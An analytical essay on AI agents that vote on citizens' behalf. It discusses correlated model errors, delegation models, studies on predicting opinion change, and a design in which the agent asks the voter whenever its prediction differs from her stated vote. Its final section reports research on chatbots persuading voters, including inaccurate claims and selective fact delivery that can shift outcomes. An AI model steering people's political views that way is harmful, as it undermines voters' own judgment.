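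A model can change the outcome of a vote even if people copy it only some of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes a standard version of the theorem in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgment. If voters are right 55% of the time by themselves, the share of correct votes when the leader is wrong is about (1 − π) × 0.55. This falls below one half once π exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Beyond that point, the majority in a large electorate is right exactly when the leader is. If 15% of a city's votes followed a model that was right 90% of the time, the city would also be right about 90% of the time, even though the other 85% of its votes were independent.

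Using several companies' models would help less than one might hope. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models often made the same mistakes, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

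effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

With k = 9 models, the result is about 2.2. It would stay below 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many equally correlated models were added. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The models are now old and the tasks were language puzzles, so the exact figures won't apply to ballots. But *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 models on four tasks, also concludes that shared errors give even a very large committee an error rate that persists.

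Shared errors would be hard to notice from an election result. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether its members are all right or all wrong. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. If most agents in Ana's city relied on the same bad forecast, the rent cap could lose by a huge margin, and people might take that as proof that the voters had been sure.

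The danger depends on what the agents follow. Agents that copy current preferences pass on their citizens' own judgments, mistakes included, so people's votes should stay about as independent as before, except where the model fills gaps in what it knows about them. Agents that follow informed preferences would all rely on the same set of facts. A wrong forecast for the rent cap would mislead both tenants who want lower rents and landlords who want higher ones, but it would push their votes in opposite directions, so some of the errors would cancel out. AI trustees would also share the model's judgment of what is good for people, so fewer of their errors would cancel out.

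The theorem is also less useful for contested questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe the existence of an objectively correct alternative as its main metaphysical assumption. There is a correct answer to whether a cap would lower rents, but there may not be one to whether current tenants matter more than future ones. If there isn't, a model that pulls everyone towards one view replaces their values with its own, without making the majority more or less accurate.

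Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in a working paper, *Jury Theorems*, that even on factual questions, making voters better informed is in tension with keeping them independent. Good information tends to come from the same few sources. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of a courtroom. Every juror hears the same evidence, so if it is misleading, adding more jurors won't help. Newspapers and official voter guides already raised this problem, so it isn't an objection only to AI.

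### The fund manager's information and the investors' preferences

Shareholder votes combine a question of fact with a question of values. Investors all want to know whether a proposal will make the company more valuable, but they may disagree about, for example, how much its environmental effects matter. In *Voting Choice*, Malenko and Malenko (2023) analyse funds that let investors vote for themselves or delegate to the fund manager. The fund company BlackRock introduced such a choice in 2021. By the third quarter of 2025, investors who together held more than 20% of eligible assets had chosen to cast their own votes.

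In the model, a proposal is equally likely to raise or lower the company's value by 1 for every investor. Each investor also places a positive or negative private value, x, on seeing the proposal pass. The manager has information about the company's value that is right with probability p, and the investors have none.

Take an investor with a positive x, whose vote will decide the result. If she votes herself, she votes yes and expects to gain x. If she delegates, the manager votes yes only when the information is favourable, which happens half the time, and the investor then expects to gain 2p − 1 from the company's value as well as x. She should delegate if

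½(2p − 1 + x) ≥ x, or x ≤ 2p − 1

The same reasoning applies to negative values. If the manager is right 75% of the time, investors with private values between −0.5 and 0.5 delegate their votes, and those with stronger views cast their own.

This is the best choice for each investor, but not always for all of them together. Someone who keeps her vote makes the result depend less on the manager's information, which everyone else would have benefited from. Malenko and Malenko illustrate this with five investors and a manager who is right 75% of the time. In one population, 60% of investors have views mild enough to delegate. In the other, only 30% do. The average gain per investor is:

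| Who votes | Mostly mild views | Mostly strong views |
|---|---|---|
| Every investor, using only their own preferences | 0.103 | 0.145 |
| Each investor chooses whether to delegate | 0.252 | 0.241 |
| The manager votes for everyone | 0.250 | 0.250 |

(The figures for investors voting on preferences alone come from applying the paper's formula to the same example.) In this example, investors gain less from having a choice when they disagree more, because fewer of them use the manager's information. The difference is only about 4%, and it isn't a general rule. If a minority had extremely strong views, the choice would be worth more than the lost information, and if those views were strong enough, even voting on preferences alone would be best.

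In this model, personal voting agents that copied investors' uninformed preferences would produce the lowest gains in the table. A single language model that cast everyone's vote based on one judgment would take the place of the manager who votes for everyone. Informed-preference agents would produce the same result as letting each investor choose whether to delegate. Malenko and Malenko show that investors who hear an unbiased manager's information and then vote for themselves cast the same votes as investors who can delegate.

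For example, suppose the manager's information is unfavourable, so the proposal has an expected effect of −0.5 on the company's value. An agent would vote no for an investor with a private value of 0.3, because the total is −0.2, but yes for an investor with a private value of 0.7, because the total is 0.2. Both votes use the same facts, but the second investor cares enough about the proposal to accept the expected loss.

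In Malenko and Malenko's model, delegation becomes less attractive when the manager has a personal reason to favour a proposal, and the investors who still delegate are mainly those who share that leaning. The manager then follows her bias more often than if everyone had delegated, because she has fewer opponents' interests to consider. Something similar could happen if an AI trustee mostly attracted people who already liked its politics. The provider would get few complaints from customers about those leanings, although its agents' votes would affect everyone.

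The model also includes the effort of research. Investors who delegate have no reason to research a proposal. They lose little if the manager is much better at research. But if many investors could easily have learned something useful, they would have done better to vote on their own independent information, for the same reason that Condorcet's voters do. An AI agent can read a proposal with very little effort, which favours delegation, but it can't replace what a tenant knows about her own building unless she tells it.

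Malenko and Malenko find that if an unbiased manager knew every investor's private value exactly, it would be best to let her cast all the votes. She could add up everyone's gains and losses and choose whatever was best for the group. Agents that interviewed each investor might bring a fund closer to that knowledge. But the manager would then be voting some people's shares against their own informed preferences to benefit the others, which a personal voting agent isn't supposed to do. The model also understates how hard an agent's job is, because it treats an investor's preference as a single number that stays the same when she learns something new. Anyone who knows that number and the facts can add them to get her informed vote.

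## Can an agent predict what a citizen would think after learning more?

Ana's agent has to guess how she would respond to evidence about housing supply. The evidence might change her mind about the rent cap, leave her unmoved, or make her suspicious of whoever sent it. In Malenko and Malenko's model, an investor's view is a number that can be added to the facts, but Ana's view is not.

Developers can check a copy of Ana's current preference by asking her, but to check a prediction of her informed vote, they would have to inform her first, and then she could cast that vote herself. Asking her to approve the agent's conclusion would be an unreliable test, because she would have to read the agent's argument first, and a persuasive argument might lead her to a vote she wouldn't have reached from the evidence alone.

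Deliberative polls provide the closest available data for checking an agent's predictions, since they record the same people's opinions before and after they learn about an issue. Two studies from 2026 ran versions of this exercise with language models.

### Five models and the Dallas briefing

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, built a simulated persona for each of the 526 participants in America in One Room, the poll held in Dallas, using 13 facts such as party, age, income and state. Five language models answered the poll's questions in character, then again with a balanced briefing placed before the question. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for every persona, Gemini answered 20 for every persona, and the other three models answered 20 for 100 personas.

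The models differed most from people on five statements about supporters of the opposing party, such as "They are not thinking clearly." Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 10. In this table, a negative shift means that hostility fell:

| | Average shift as reported | With the one charitable statement reversed |
|---|---|---|
| People in Dallas | −0.21 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | +0.53 |
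| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | – |

Wali and Tayyab conclude that GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction, DeepSeek barely moved, and the other three moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far. That last figure is too high because the reported average scores all five statements the same way, even though agreeing more with one of them, that opponents have good reasons, means being less hostile. Reversing the score for that statement, as in the last column, roughly triples the human shift. Gemini then overshoots by a factor of about two instead of more than six, and the overshoots for Claude and Llama would probably shrink too, but GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction.

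The comparison is also uneven, because the people in Dallas met and talked for a long weekend while the models only read a briefing. Spending time with supporters of the other party may well have reduced hostility more than the reading did. DeepSeek's near-zero shift, which the study counts as a failure, might be about right for people who only read the briefing. In some earlier deliberative polls, information alone changed few opinions.

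In a follow-up experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, and both GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas became less hostile by 0.75 points. These articles gave the personas no reason to think better of the other party, so more than half of Gemini's apparent response to the real briefing may have had nothing to do with its content.

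On policy questions, which are closer to what a voting agent has to predict, GPT-5.1 looks much better on average, but it understates how often individuals change their minds. Across 47 of these questions, its average shift was within 0.04 points of the human one. People's answers moved by about two points on average, but in both directions, so the moves largely cancelled out. Nearly half of the participants' answers moved by at least two points, compared with 8% of GPT-5.1's. A model can therefore match the average shift by changing hardly any answers, which would be no use to the people whose minds did change.

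Wali and Tayyab also compared each GPT-5.1 persona with its real counterpart on the statements about opponents. When both shifted, they did so in opposite directions 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

All five models are now old, and they had to reply with only a number. Letting Gemini reason in writing first barely reduced its overshoot. A more serious limitation is that the personas included none of the participants' stated opinions. A real agent's data would at least include Ana's current support for the rent cap.

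### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

In 2017 a public committee in South Korea asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Between the start and the end of a process that included presentations, study materials and a three-day discussion session, the undecided fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. Support for resuming rose from about 37% of the whole panel to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. The split among those who took a side barely changed, with 57.0% favouring resuming at the start, 59.3% after the presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after the discussion session.

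Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce this with six models. For each model, they built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the committee's first survey, and gave each agent the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents chose a side, read a short summary of each side's case, chose again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

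The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side:

| | At the start | After reading | After the debate | After writing alone | After the debate, if told the person's real first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
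| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The agents started between 29% and 89%, and after the debate all six models had a majority for halting construction. They missed the panel's final figure by 10 to 29 points. A prediction that the panel's first answer would not change would have missed by 2.2 points.

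When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming, and having this information should have helped them. When Jang and colleagues gave the plant a fictional name, no model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three moved further away. So having information about the outcome doesn't seem to explain the errors.

The "writing alone" column comes from a control in which each agent again wrote three statements but saw only its own earlier ones. The final figures were within nine points of the debating agents' in every model, and all six again favoured halting. If the debate had been changing the agents' opinions, the isolated agents should have moved less or ended up somewhere else.

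The same thing happened in a separate set of debates on Korean environmental and family policy. Across the six models, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides during a debate, and 39% to 44% changed sides while writing alone. Jang and colleagues also had GPT-6-sol debate in groups that began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other, or evenly split. On six of seven questions, all three ended close together. The result seems to have depended much more on the model than on the discussion.

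This is a serious problem for an agent that aims at Ana's reflective preference. Its developer might simulate weeks of discussion between Ana, her neighbours and her landlord, and get a sensible transcript in which she changes her mind for good reasons. Other models rated the Korean transcripts as respectful and well argued, but groups in which nobody changed sides scored about as well as groups in which many did. A sensible transcript is therefore poor evidence that the real Ana would change her mind.

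The agents also responded strangely to the stated source of an argument. Jang and colleagues showed each agent one argument against its position, under four different labels. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the label said that the argument was their own previous statement. With no label, 36% to 91% switched, and 10% to 57% did when the label named another participant as the source. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to an expert than when it had no label. There is no human comparison for this test, but it is a warning to anyone who writes prompts for a voting agent. Mentioning that an economist wrote the housing study could affect whether Ana's agent predicts that the study would change her mind.

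The study leaves open whether models can predict informed opinions. The models had summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, while the panel had study materials, expert presentations and three days together. The models also ran with reasoning turned off. The committee never released individual answers from the later surveys, so only totals can be compared, and nobody can tell whether an agent predicted some people very well.

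The simulations may still be useful for collecting arguments for people to consider, as Jang and colleagues suggest, since the debating agents raised varied reasons on both sides. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (Rountree and Gastil, 2026) likewise recommends simulations that support human judgment rather than replace it. A simulated debate about the rent cap might produce an argument that belongs in Ana's briefing, even if it couldn't predict her response.

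### Does it help to know the person better?

Both studies worked from thin profiles. A personal voting agent could have hours of interviews, and it would certainly know how its citizen intended to vote before learning more. The last column of the Shin-Kori table gives a first idea of how much knowing that intention helps. When agents were told their person's first answer, five of the six models ended with a majority for resuming. But this was mostly because the agents stuck to the answer they were given, in effect predicting that people wouldn't change their minds. Without being told that answer, between 30% and 49% of the agents had chosen the opposite side after reading the summaries. Once told, nearly all of those switched to the person's first answer.

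Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the closest person-by-person test in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. Everyone read three online comments on each topic and gave their opinion again. Six models then predicted each person's second answer from their first answer, the same comments, and a profile of their demographics and personality.

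On a five-point scale, the best model's predictions were off by 0.64 points on average and the worst model's by 0.90. Five of the six models did not predict significantly too high or too low overall, so their errors mostly cancelled out across people. All six failed without people's real first answers. The demographic and personality details made no consistent difference, which suggests that the thin profiles in the other studies contained the wrong kind of facts as well as too few.

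Two of the errors that Pohl and colleagues found would matter for Ana. People often kept their original opinion, and those who changed it tended to change it a lot, but the models predicted many more small changes. The models were also no better than chance at ranking the three comments by how convincing each person had found them. People disagreed about which comments were good, while the models picked the same ones whoever they were simulating. An agent with this fault could identify an argument that persuades people in general but couldn't predict whether that argument would persuade Ana.

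It is unclear whether any of these models beat the simplest forecast, which is that nobody will change their views. The average error of that forecast is the average distance that people moved. Pohl and colleagues didn't make this comparison in their main tests, but they have published their data, so another researcher could make it in an afternoon.

A profile can also include someone's reasons in their own words. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a forum where people post an opinion, explain it, and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. Eight models read the original post and one reply, and judged whether that reply had worked. Half the replies had. Agreement between the models and the posters, measured by Cohen's κ, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. This statistic is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and since half the replies had worked,

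κ = 2 × (share of correct judgments) − 1

so the models were right between 54% and 59% of the time. New material tended to persuade the posters, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to what the poster had already written.

Every poster in the data had changed their mind after some reply, so the models had to work out which argument did it, whereas Ana's agent has to predict whether she would change her mind at all after reading everything relevant. The models' task was also harder than it looks, because some posters may never have read the replies they didn't mark. Still, these models had more of each person's own reasoning than the Dallas and Shin-Kori agents did, and they did only slightly better than guessing.

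Training might help more than longer profiles. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans discussing controversial topics in groups of four, and collected their private opinions before and after. They then simulated the discussions with language models, giving each simulated participant a real person's demographics, first opinion and written reasons. Without fine-tuning, the simulated participants came to agree with one another far more than the real people did. One person thought mainstream news was biased both before and after the discussion, but the simulated version moved to the opposite end of the scale. After they fine-tuned three small models on other people's discussions, the simulated groups behaved much more like the real ones, including on new topics. The fine-tuned models also made smaller errors in predicting how opinions changed, though they didn't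 eliminate them.

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used the richest profiles so far, built from each person's answers to 500 earlier survey questions. Each profile was about 127,000 characters, the length of a short book. GPT-5.4 used them to predict how each person would respond to opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice about organ donation or green energy. Its estimates of the difference in responses between the two versions were substantially biased. But the study tested reactions to wording, and people may be easier or harder to predict when they learn a relevant fact.

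No published study seems to have given an agent a detailed profile of someone's political views, had it predict how that person would vote on a measure after learning about it, and then informed the person to check the prediction.

### The forecast to beat

Such a study would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would recruit people before a vote on several unfamiliar measures, interview them at length, and ask how they would vote now. An agent for each person would then predict their vote after reading a particular briefing. The researchers would store the predictions where neither the participants nor the developers could see them, and randomly divide the participants into three groups. One group would answer the same questions again later, the second would read the briefing first, and the third would read and discuss it first. Everyone would cast their second vote in private.

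People who only read the briefing would reveal their informed preferences, at least as the briefing defines them. Those who also discussed it would reveal something closer to their reflective preferences. An agent might predict one well and the other badly, so it has to predict the result of a stated procedure. Different ways of informing people can have quite different effects. When Hewitt and colleagues had people talk to a language model about questions from America in One Room, opinions moved by 0.94 points on average, about half as far as policy opinions moved in Dallas. Unlike the original deliberation, the conversations spread people's opinions further apart.

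People often change their answers for no reason, as Jenke and King's respondents did, so one group is asked again without reading the briefing. In the two international polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, the control groups' opinions even drew closer together on the second survey, although nobody had given them any information. An agent might therefore seem to predict the effect of learning when it has only identified people who waver. If it can predict the effect of learning, its predicted switches should come true more often among people who read the briefing than among those who didn't.

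The agent then has to beat the forecast that nobody changes their vote. Let s be the share of people who switch after reading the briefing. The no-change forecast is right for everyone else, so its accuracy is 1 − s. Suppose the agent correctly predicts a switch for a share h of the people who do switch, and wrongly predicts one for a share f of those who don't. Its accuracy is

sh + (1 − s)(1 − f)

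which is higher than 1 − s only if

h / f > (1 − s) / s

If one person in five switches, the agent's predictions of a switch will be right more often than wrong only if it is more than four times as likely to predict a switch for someone who switches as for someone who doesn't. If one in ten switches, it must be more than nine times as likely. An agent that correctly predicted half of those switches would then have to wrongly predict a switch for fewer than 6% of the people who don't switch.

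Current models may be far from able to predict what a citizen would think after learning more. Chen and colleagues tested eight models on forum posts. One of them, GLM-4.7, picked out 38% of the replies that had changed someone's mind, but also wrongly picked out 27% of those that hadn't. The comparison is loose because the test concerned replies rather than people. But an agent with the same rates would be less accurate than one that never predicted a change of mind, unless more than about 40% of people changed their minds.

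The no-change forecast can't be used for people who start without a view, such as Ana on the water bonds and more than a third of the Shin-Kori panel. For them, researchers could compare the agent with a simpler one that infers a vote from the person's existing values, without adding any facts. People with and without an initial view need separate scores, because an agent could do worse than the no-change forecast for the first group and still be valuable to the second.

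A test should also compare the agent with a forecast that assumes every member of a party changes by the party's average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which had models fill in personality questionnaires as particular people, warns that a model can have a low average error just by staying close to typical answers. If an agent with ten hours of interviews did no better than the party average, the interviews would have added nothing to its predictions.

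The cost of a test shouldn't be the main obstacle. Suppose one person in five switches, and the agent predicts half of those switches but also wrongly predicts a switch for 8% of the people who don't switch. It would be right 83.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the no-change forecast. About 1,000 votes from people who had read the briefing should usually be enough to detect that difference, or somewhat more because one person's votes aren't independent of each other. With five measures per person, that is a few hundred people in each group, fewer than took part in Dallas.

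Good results would apply only to measures and people like those in the test, and they would still be averages. To check whether her own agent understands her, Ana could have it seal its predictions for five measures, then read about all five and compare the predictions with her new views. But if she switches on about one vote in ten, there is a 59% chance that she won't switch on any of the five. An agent that never predicted a change would then have a perfect record, so she would learn very little about her own agent.

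## Could the agent inform the citizen instead of guessing?

Nobody has yet shown that an agent can reliably predict Ana's informed vote. But the agent could show her the evidence on housing supply and ask how she wants to vote. This would take some of her time, though there may be a reason to prefer it even if the agent's predictions were perfect.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object that agents like those built by Gudiño-Rosero and by Jarrett's team treat people's preferences as static, because they extrapolate from an initial survey and give people no chance to update their answers. They think developers could fix this by going back to people over several rounds. The deeper problem they see is that someone who sends an agent never meets the people who disagree with her. Such meetings produce better-considered views, but Lazar and Manuali also think that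 seeing a question from an opponent's side, and changing one's mind because of the exchange, is valuable in itself. Even if Ana's agent could perfectly predict what she would think after talking to her landlord, she would miss what they value in the conversation itself.

The complaint about static preferences applies to a copying agent that interviews Ana once in January, but less to one that asks her again before each vote. Idealizing agents do allow for change, but they work out the change without involving the citizen. An agent that votes Ana's reflective preference skips the weeks of discussion that Lazar and Manuali value. Their deeper objection is therefore strongest against this agent, even though it seems to take deliberation most seriously. The objection matters less for informed preference, because Ana can learn about housing supply from a page of figures, and it isn't obvious that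 she should have to learn about it by talking to her landlord.

The objection also depends on what Ana would do without an agent. Plenty of people vote on things like water bonds without discussing them with anyone, and an agent that cast those votes would not replace any discussion. It would do harm if it led Ana to stop going to tenants' meetings. Lazar and Manuali similarly worry that nobody develops civic virtue by handing politics to software.

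The experiment by Anthis and colleagues is only a partial test, because the other speakers in its discussions were four AI agents playing citizens. People changed their own budgets slightly more after joining a discussion than after sending an agent. When asked to compare sending an agent with a discussion among humans, participants split about evenly.

Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions but use them to help people find, translate and simplify political information. An agent that briefs Ana and leaves the vote to her would fit that role.

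### Matching views or forming them

Designers of voting advice websites have faced this choice for years. A user answers questions about policy, and the site ranks the parties or candidates by how closely they agree with those answers. Fossen and Anderson (2014), in *What's the point of voting advice applications?*, call this the "matching model" and distinguish it from helping users to form their views. Designers who match parties to whatever answers users give are taking a side in a debate about democracy. According to Democratic Audit's summary of Fossen and Anderson's research project, many deliberative democrats think politics is mainly about transforming preferences, and that preferences are a suitable guide to lawmaking only if they are well considered.

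Neither an agent that copies Ana's current preferences nor one that predicts her informed preferences helps her form a view. Both apply the matching model and then cast the vote too, but the predicting agent matches the ballot to views she hasn't formed yet.

Some newer tools try to give voters more information. Kamoen and Liebrecht (2026), in *Stimulating deliberative democracy through Voting Advice Applications*, study how adding summaries of the arguments to a site affects users' neutral and no-opinion answers. Villaplana and Malý (2026), in *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections*, built prompts that have a language model gather public information about candidates, including their policies, integrity and leadership style, and the voter then chooses a candidate.

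People who visit these sites have already decided to spend time on their vote, but Ana got an agent because she is busy. An agent that informs her therefore has to be selective about when it asks for her attention.

### Corrections, settings and approval

An agent could correct only the factual errors that its citizen would recognise as errors. The clearest case is a misread ballot. Suppose a measure would repeal a law Ana supports, and she says yes because she thinks a yes keeps the law. Few people in her position would mind if the agent voted no. But the rule gets harder to apply as the facts become more disputed, because the agent has to predict whether Ana would recognise the error. The evidence against the rent cap is a forecast, and she may distrust forecasts. Silent correction is therefore safest when the text of the measure settles the question. Even then, she learns nothing from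 it, so she could make the same mistake next year.

Ana could instead choose a target for each topic. She might want the agent to copy her current preference on abortion, which she has thought about for years, follow her informed preference on municipal bonds, and ask her about housing. This would reflect that she trusts her own judgment more on some subjects than on others. But a bond that pays for new flats falls under both bonds and housing. She would also have to know where she is badly informed. She feels sure about rent caps, so she might choose copying for the one subject on which a false belief decides her vote. These settings would work better as a list of topics on which the agent must always follow what she said.

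Another option is to show Ana the predicted informed vote and let her approve it. She would make the final decision only if she looked at it. Habermolt sends each user a weekly email about the one recent action by their agent that a language model judges most likely to misrepresent them. But Low and colleagues found that few users ever revised an opinion, and the others may not have looked.

People who do look may be too easily satisfied. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the United Kingdom help build agents to represent them on home energy, a subject on which few people have settled views. A model wrote a description of each person from their survey answers. In an interview, the person corrected the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, Fell updated the description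 and ran the test again.

Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell separately gave the people and their agents five new scenarios, agreement between person and agent ranged from almost complete to almost none. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, and no agent chose the neutral option, though some people did. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power is scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on it, the agent supported slower charging.

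The participants never saw these results. During the interviews, Fell kept revising their agents, so most participants saw theirs end up giving the right answer. Fell suggests that they also liked the agent because they had helped to make it, and took general statements to be about them personally. He calls this combination an "overtrust engine". The study had no comparison group with ready-made agents, so it can't show that helping to build an agent caused the trust. Its sample of 12 people is also too small to estimate how common the problem is.

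Fell observed that some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and adopted it. One man who had opposed automatic control of his appliances read his agent's answer and decided that he only objected to control by outsiders. The agent may have helped him express what he already thought, or given him a new opinion. He would have approved the answer in either case, so his approval doesn't show which happened. Ana's agent should therefore ask for her own answer before showing her its guess.

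### Asking only when the votes differ

The agent could also use its prediction only to decide when to interrupt Ana. By default it would vote her current preference, and it would ask her whenever it expected the facts to change her vote. The procedure would be:

1. Ask Ana how she would vote now and why, before showing her anything.
2. Predict her informed vote from a factual briefing, keeping her stated values fixed, and don't show her the prediction.
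3. If the two votes agree, cast that vote.
4. If they differ, find the smallest set of facts that explains the difference. If no fact connects the new vote to a value she has stated, cast her current vote.
5. Otherwise, send her those facts with their source and how certain they are, together with the strongest fact in favour of her current vote.
6. Ask how she wants to vote, and cast that vote whatever the agent predicted.
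7. Store her answer next to the prediction.

If she doesn't reply before the deadline, the agent casts the vote she last gave it.

Ana supports the rent cap because she expects it to lower rents overall. The agent predicts she would oppose it if she were informed, and the forecast about housing supply explains the whole difference between her current and informed preferences. So the agent writes to her that, according to an independent forecast, the cap has a 70% chance of raising average rents by 3% and a 30% chance of lowering them by 5%. It adds that the cap would protect current tenants from large increases either way.

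Ana might answer no, and so reach her informed preference herself. She might say yes because she cares more about current tenants than the agent realised, in which case the agent votes yes and records the reason it missed. Or she might want to talk to her neighbours first. The agent can then tell her when the tenants' association meets and ask again the day before the deadline. This partly answers Lazar and Manuali, since the agent can't replace Ana's opponents but can give her a reason to meet them.

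The agent never considers what would be good for Ana. She is about to move, so the cap may be against her interests, but that affects the prediction only if she has said her own rent is one of her reasons.

The procedure makes a wrong prediction much less costly. If the agent wrongly expects Ana to change her mind, she spends a few minutes reading and keeps her vote. Suppose that she would switch on a share s of measures after reading about them, and that the agent predicts a share h of those switches. If it asks her each time it predicts one, the share of her final votes that match her informed preference is

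1 − s(1 − h)

False alarms don't appear in the formula because Ana corrects them. The table assumes that she would switch on one measure in five. The stronger agent predicts half of the switches and raises a false alarm on 8% of the other measures. The weaker one predicts 38% of the switches and raises a false alarm on 27% of the other measures, which were GLM-4.7's rates on forum posts.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
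|---|---|---|
| Always casts Ana's current vote | 80% match | 80% match |
| Casts the vote it predicts | 84% match | 66% match |
| Asks when its prediction differs | 90% match | 88% match |
| Questions in fifty votes | about 8 | about 15 |

The weaker agent does harm if it acts on its predictions but is useful if it only asks. An agent that asked about a random half of the measures would also reach 90%, but Ana would get 25 questions. With this design, better predictions mainly save her time.

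These figures depend on Ana answering every question and on a short message informing her as well as the full briefing would. The agent also never finds out about the switches it fails to predict. It could estimate how many it misses by sending her the facts on a few randomly chosen measures where it doesn't expect her to switch.

A harder problem is that the facts that explain a gap all favour the predicted vote. Suppose 1,000 people support a measure and 1,000 oppose it, and each side is unaware of a fact that would change 100 of its members' minds. If the agents find both facts, the vote stays tied. If they find only the fact that counts against the measure, they write only to its supporters, and support drops to 45%. The agents would shift the result without saying anything false. Adding a fact for the other side to each message helps, but the opponents in this example would still receive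 no message.

### Can an AI inform without steering?

Chatbots also seem to persuade people most effectively with facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, published in *Science* later that year), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers told the models to win people over to a particular position and tested eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. Using facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

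An agent that limits itself to facts could therefore still strongly influence Ana. Its knowledge of her may be less dangerous than one might expect, since tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point of persuasion. The number of claims mattered more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive.

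This is a good reason to send Ana two or three checked facts instead of a long list. It also favours a written note over a chat, because conversations persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. But with a note, Ana can't ask about anything she doesn't understand, and chats may persuade more partly because they answer people's real questions.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found similar effects on the choice between candidates. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations had larger effects than video adverts usually do. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they moved people in the United States by a couple of points out of 100. The effects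 in Canada and Poland were larger. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". So telling Ana's agent to be accurate may not be enough to make its briefings balanced.

More recent work suggests that AI can change people's behaviour as well as their opinions, and that it can out-persuade expert humans. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour, including donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions.

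The researchers in all of these experiments wanted the chatbot to persuade people. Ana's agent wouldn't be told to persuade her, so the study by Hewitt and colleagues is closer to her situation. They recruited 4,088 Americans and gave each of them one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls. Three quarters discussed their topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest talked to a model about travel. The models' only instruction for the policy discussions was to keep their name and maker secret. People talked for about ten minutes on average, and 44% said the conversation had changed their views.

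Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. This held for political proposals and for proposals about how chatbots should behave, which made up half of the topics. People who talked about travel instead showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic seems to have caused it. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others.

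This is encouraging evidence that a model with no side to argue for can inform people without pushing them toward views they wouldn't reach by discussing the question with other citizens. But the evidence is about averages, and two groups can move the same distance on average while different people change their minds. The agreement would also be weaker evidence if the models and the people who wrote the polls' briefings shared a bias.

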